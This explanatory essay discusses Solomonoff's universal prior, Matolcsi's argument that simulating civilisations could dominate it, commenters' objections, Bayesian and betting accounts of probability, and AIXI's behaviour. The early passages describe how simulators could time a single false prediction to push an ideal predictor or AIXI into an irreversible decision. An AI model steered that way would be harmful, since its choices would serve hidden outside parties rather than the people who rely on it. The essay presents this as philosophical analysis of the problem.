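Suppose an important decision depends on tomorrow's weather. If s is 0.9, the ordinary chance of rain is 30%, and the simulators always show rain, then the probability of rain is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.93.

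Matolcsi thinks s could be large because we seem to live at an unusual time, when our species will probably either spread to many planets or die out. Only a tiny fraction of a universe's usable energy powers biological minds at such a time, while an advanced civilisation could capture a large fraction of it. He argues that simulated minds would far outweigh real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilisation used a billionth of its resources to simulate them. For this to hold, the fraction of energy that powers the real minds must be much smaller than 10^−18, the product of those two figures.

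The simulators may not need to simulate anybody. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay imagines that they build giant antimatter statues inscribed with the observations, because a short program could easily find such statues. Most of the weight would then come from inscriptions with no observer present.

Solomonoff's guarantees limit this kind of manipulation. If the simulators' output differs from what really happens, the next observation rules out their programs. M can make only a limited number of serious errors if a program generates the real observations. But the simulators can choose when to cause these errors, and a single one could be enough if the decision is irreversible, like opening the door.

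Other objections concern the lengths of the programs. One is that the decision-maker might be easy to locate. Matolcsi himself suggests giving a distance and a time from the coldest spot in the universe's history, which may be in a human laboratory. He still expects the rest of space and time to outweigh the real decision-maker. Another objection is that the simulators have to guess which universal machine the decision-maker uses, because the machine determines which locators are short.

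One commenter doubts that the shortest programs consist of a world and a locator. For example, if someone stores their observations on a hard drive for an ideal predictor, the shortest program might find the drive and then continue with endless zeros. This objection makes the simulators' share harder to estimate, but it is no reason to trust the prior's ordinary predictions.

Another reply is that it may be sensible for a person to act as if they were not in a simulation, whatever the probability that they are. If the person's real and simulated copies all reason alike, the person in effect chooses for all of them, and the real copy's choice probably has the largest consequences. AIXI can't use this reply because it maximizes only its own rewards, which the simulators can also supply.

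Premises 3 to 5 depend on the motives of unknown civilisations and on program lengths that nobody can compute, so there is no good way to estimate s. That is already a problem for anyone who defines probabilities by M, because even the chance of rain then depends on s.

### Probabilities without a formal prior

Many philosophers never expected a formula to supply the prior. On the view that Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to fit together and respond properly to evidence, but it doesn't determine where they start. The prior expresses assumptions about the world, which suit some circumstances and not others. The philosopher Colin Howson, who defended a version of this view in 2000, regarded Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic, which can show what follows from someone's premises but not that the premises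 are true. By this standard, the assumption that a program generates the observations is another premise, and no prior is universal.

Matolcsi finds this too permissive. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi wants to say that the friend is wrong, not just that the friend has different tastes. But he also rejects formal priors, because they rule out some worlds arbitrarily, depend on the choice of machine and give simulators too much influence. So he tries to define probabilities by bets. Your probability for an event is 10% if you are indifferent between winning a prize when the event happens and winning the same prize when a random number generator produces a number below 0.1.

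The answer then depends on the prize. Money is a poor prize for a bet on hyperinflation, since ten dollars would buy very little if you won. Chocolate works better, but not in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can have chocolate if the coin landed heads, or instead have it with probability p. If eating it twice and forgetting both times is twice as good as eating it once, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If the second, identical experience adds nothing, all that matters is whether she gets chocolate at least once. Betting on heads gives her a 1/2 chance of that, so she is indifferent when

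½ p + ½ (1 − (1 − p)²) = ½

which makes p about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads thus depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's best candidate for a prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. This prize still fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside or outside it. He concludes that probabilities are useful for questions like tomorrow's weather, where he assumes that the world is material and not a simulation. For stranger questions, he would ask only which available action makes the world better by his values. But he admits he still needs some way to weigh an action's consequences in different possible worlds, and those weights would largely function as a prior.

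Several commenters object that bets add problems about value to the existing problems about probability. One also argues that M's predictions were the wrong place to look for a definition. Someone who has seen the first thousand binary digits of pi can reasonably give the next digit a probability of 50%, even though an ideal predictor would be almost certain of it. On this view, we are guessing whether Bigfoot is in the room, not what M would predict, and M is only a useful model of good reasoning.

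Defenders of the universal prior can accept most of this and still claim an advantage over Howson's view. Whatever nature is like, the regret bound keeps M from doing much worse than any computable method of prediction. Sterkenburg likens this to Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can. Defenders also expect all reasonably natural machines to give Bigfoot nearly the same low probability after a lifetime of evidence. One commenter suspects this holds even for machines with a halting oracle, though nobody has a definition of "natural" that could be used to prove it.

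This answer is better for predictors than for agents, because the regret bound compares methods on the same observations, and agents with different policies see different things. With the exchanged codes, AIXI soon correctly predicts everything that happens in its room. But if there is a second region, it earns 0.4 per round for life, while an agent that opened the door would earn 1 per round.
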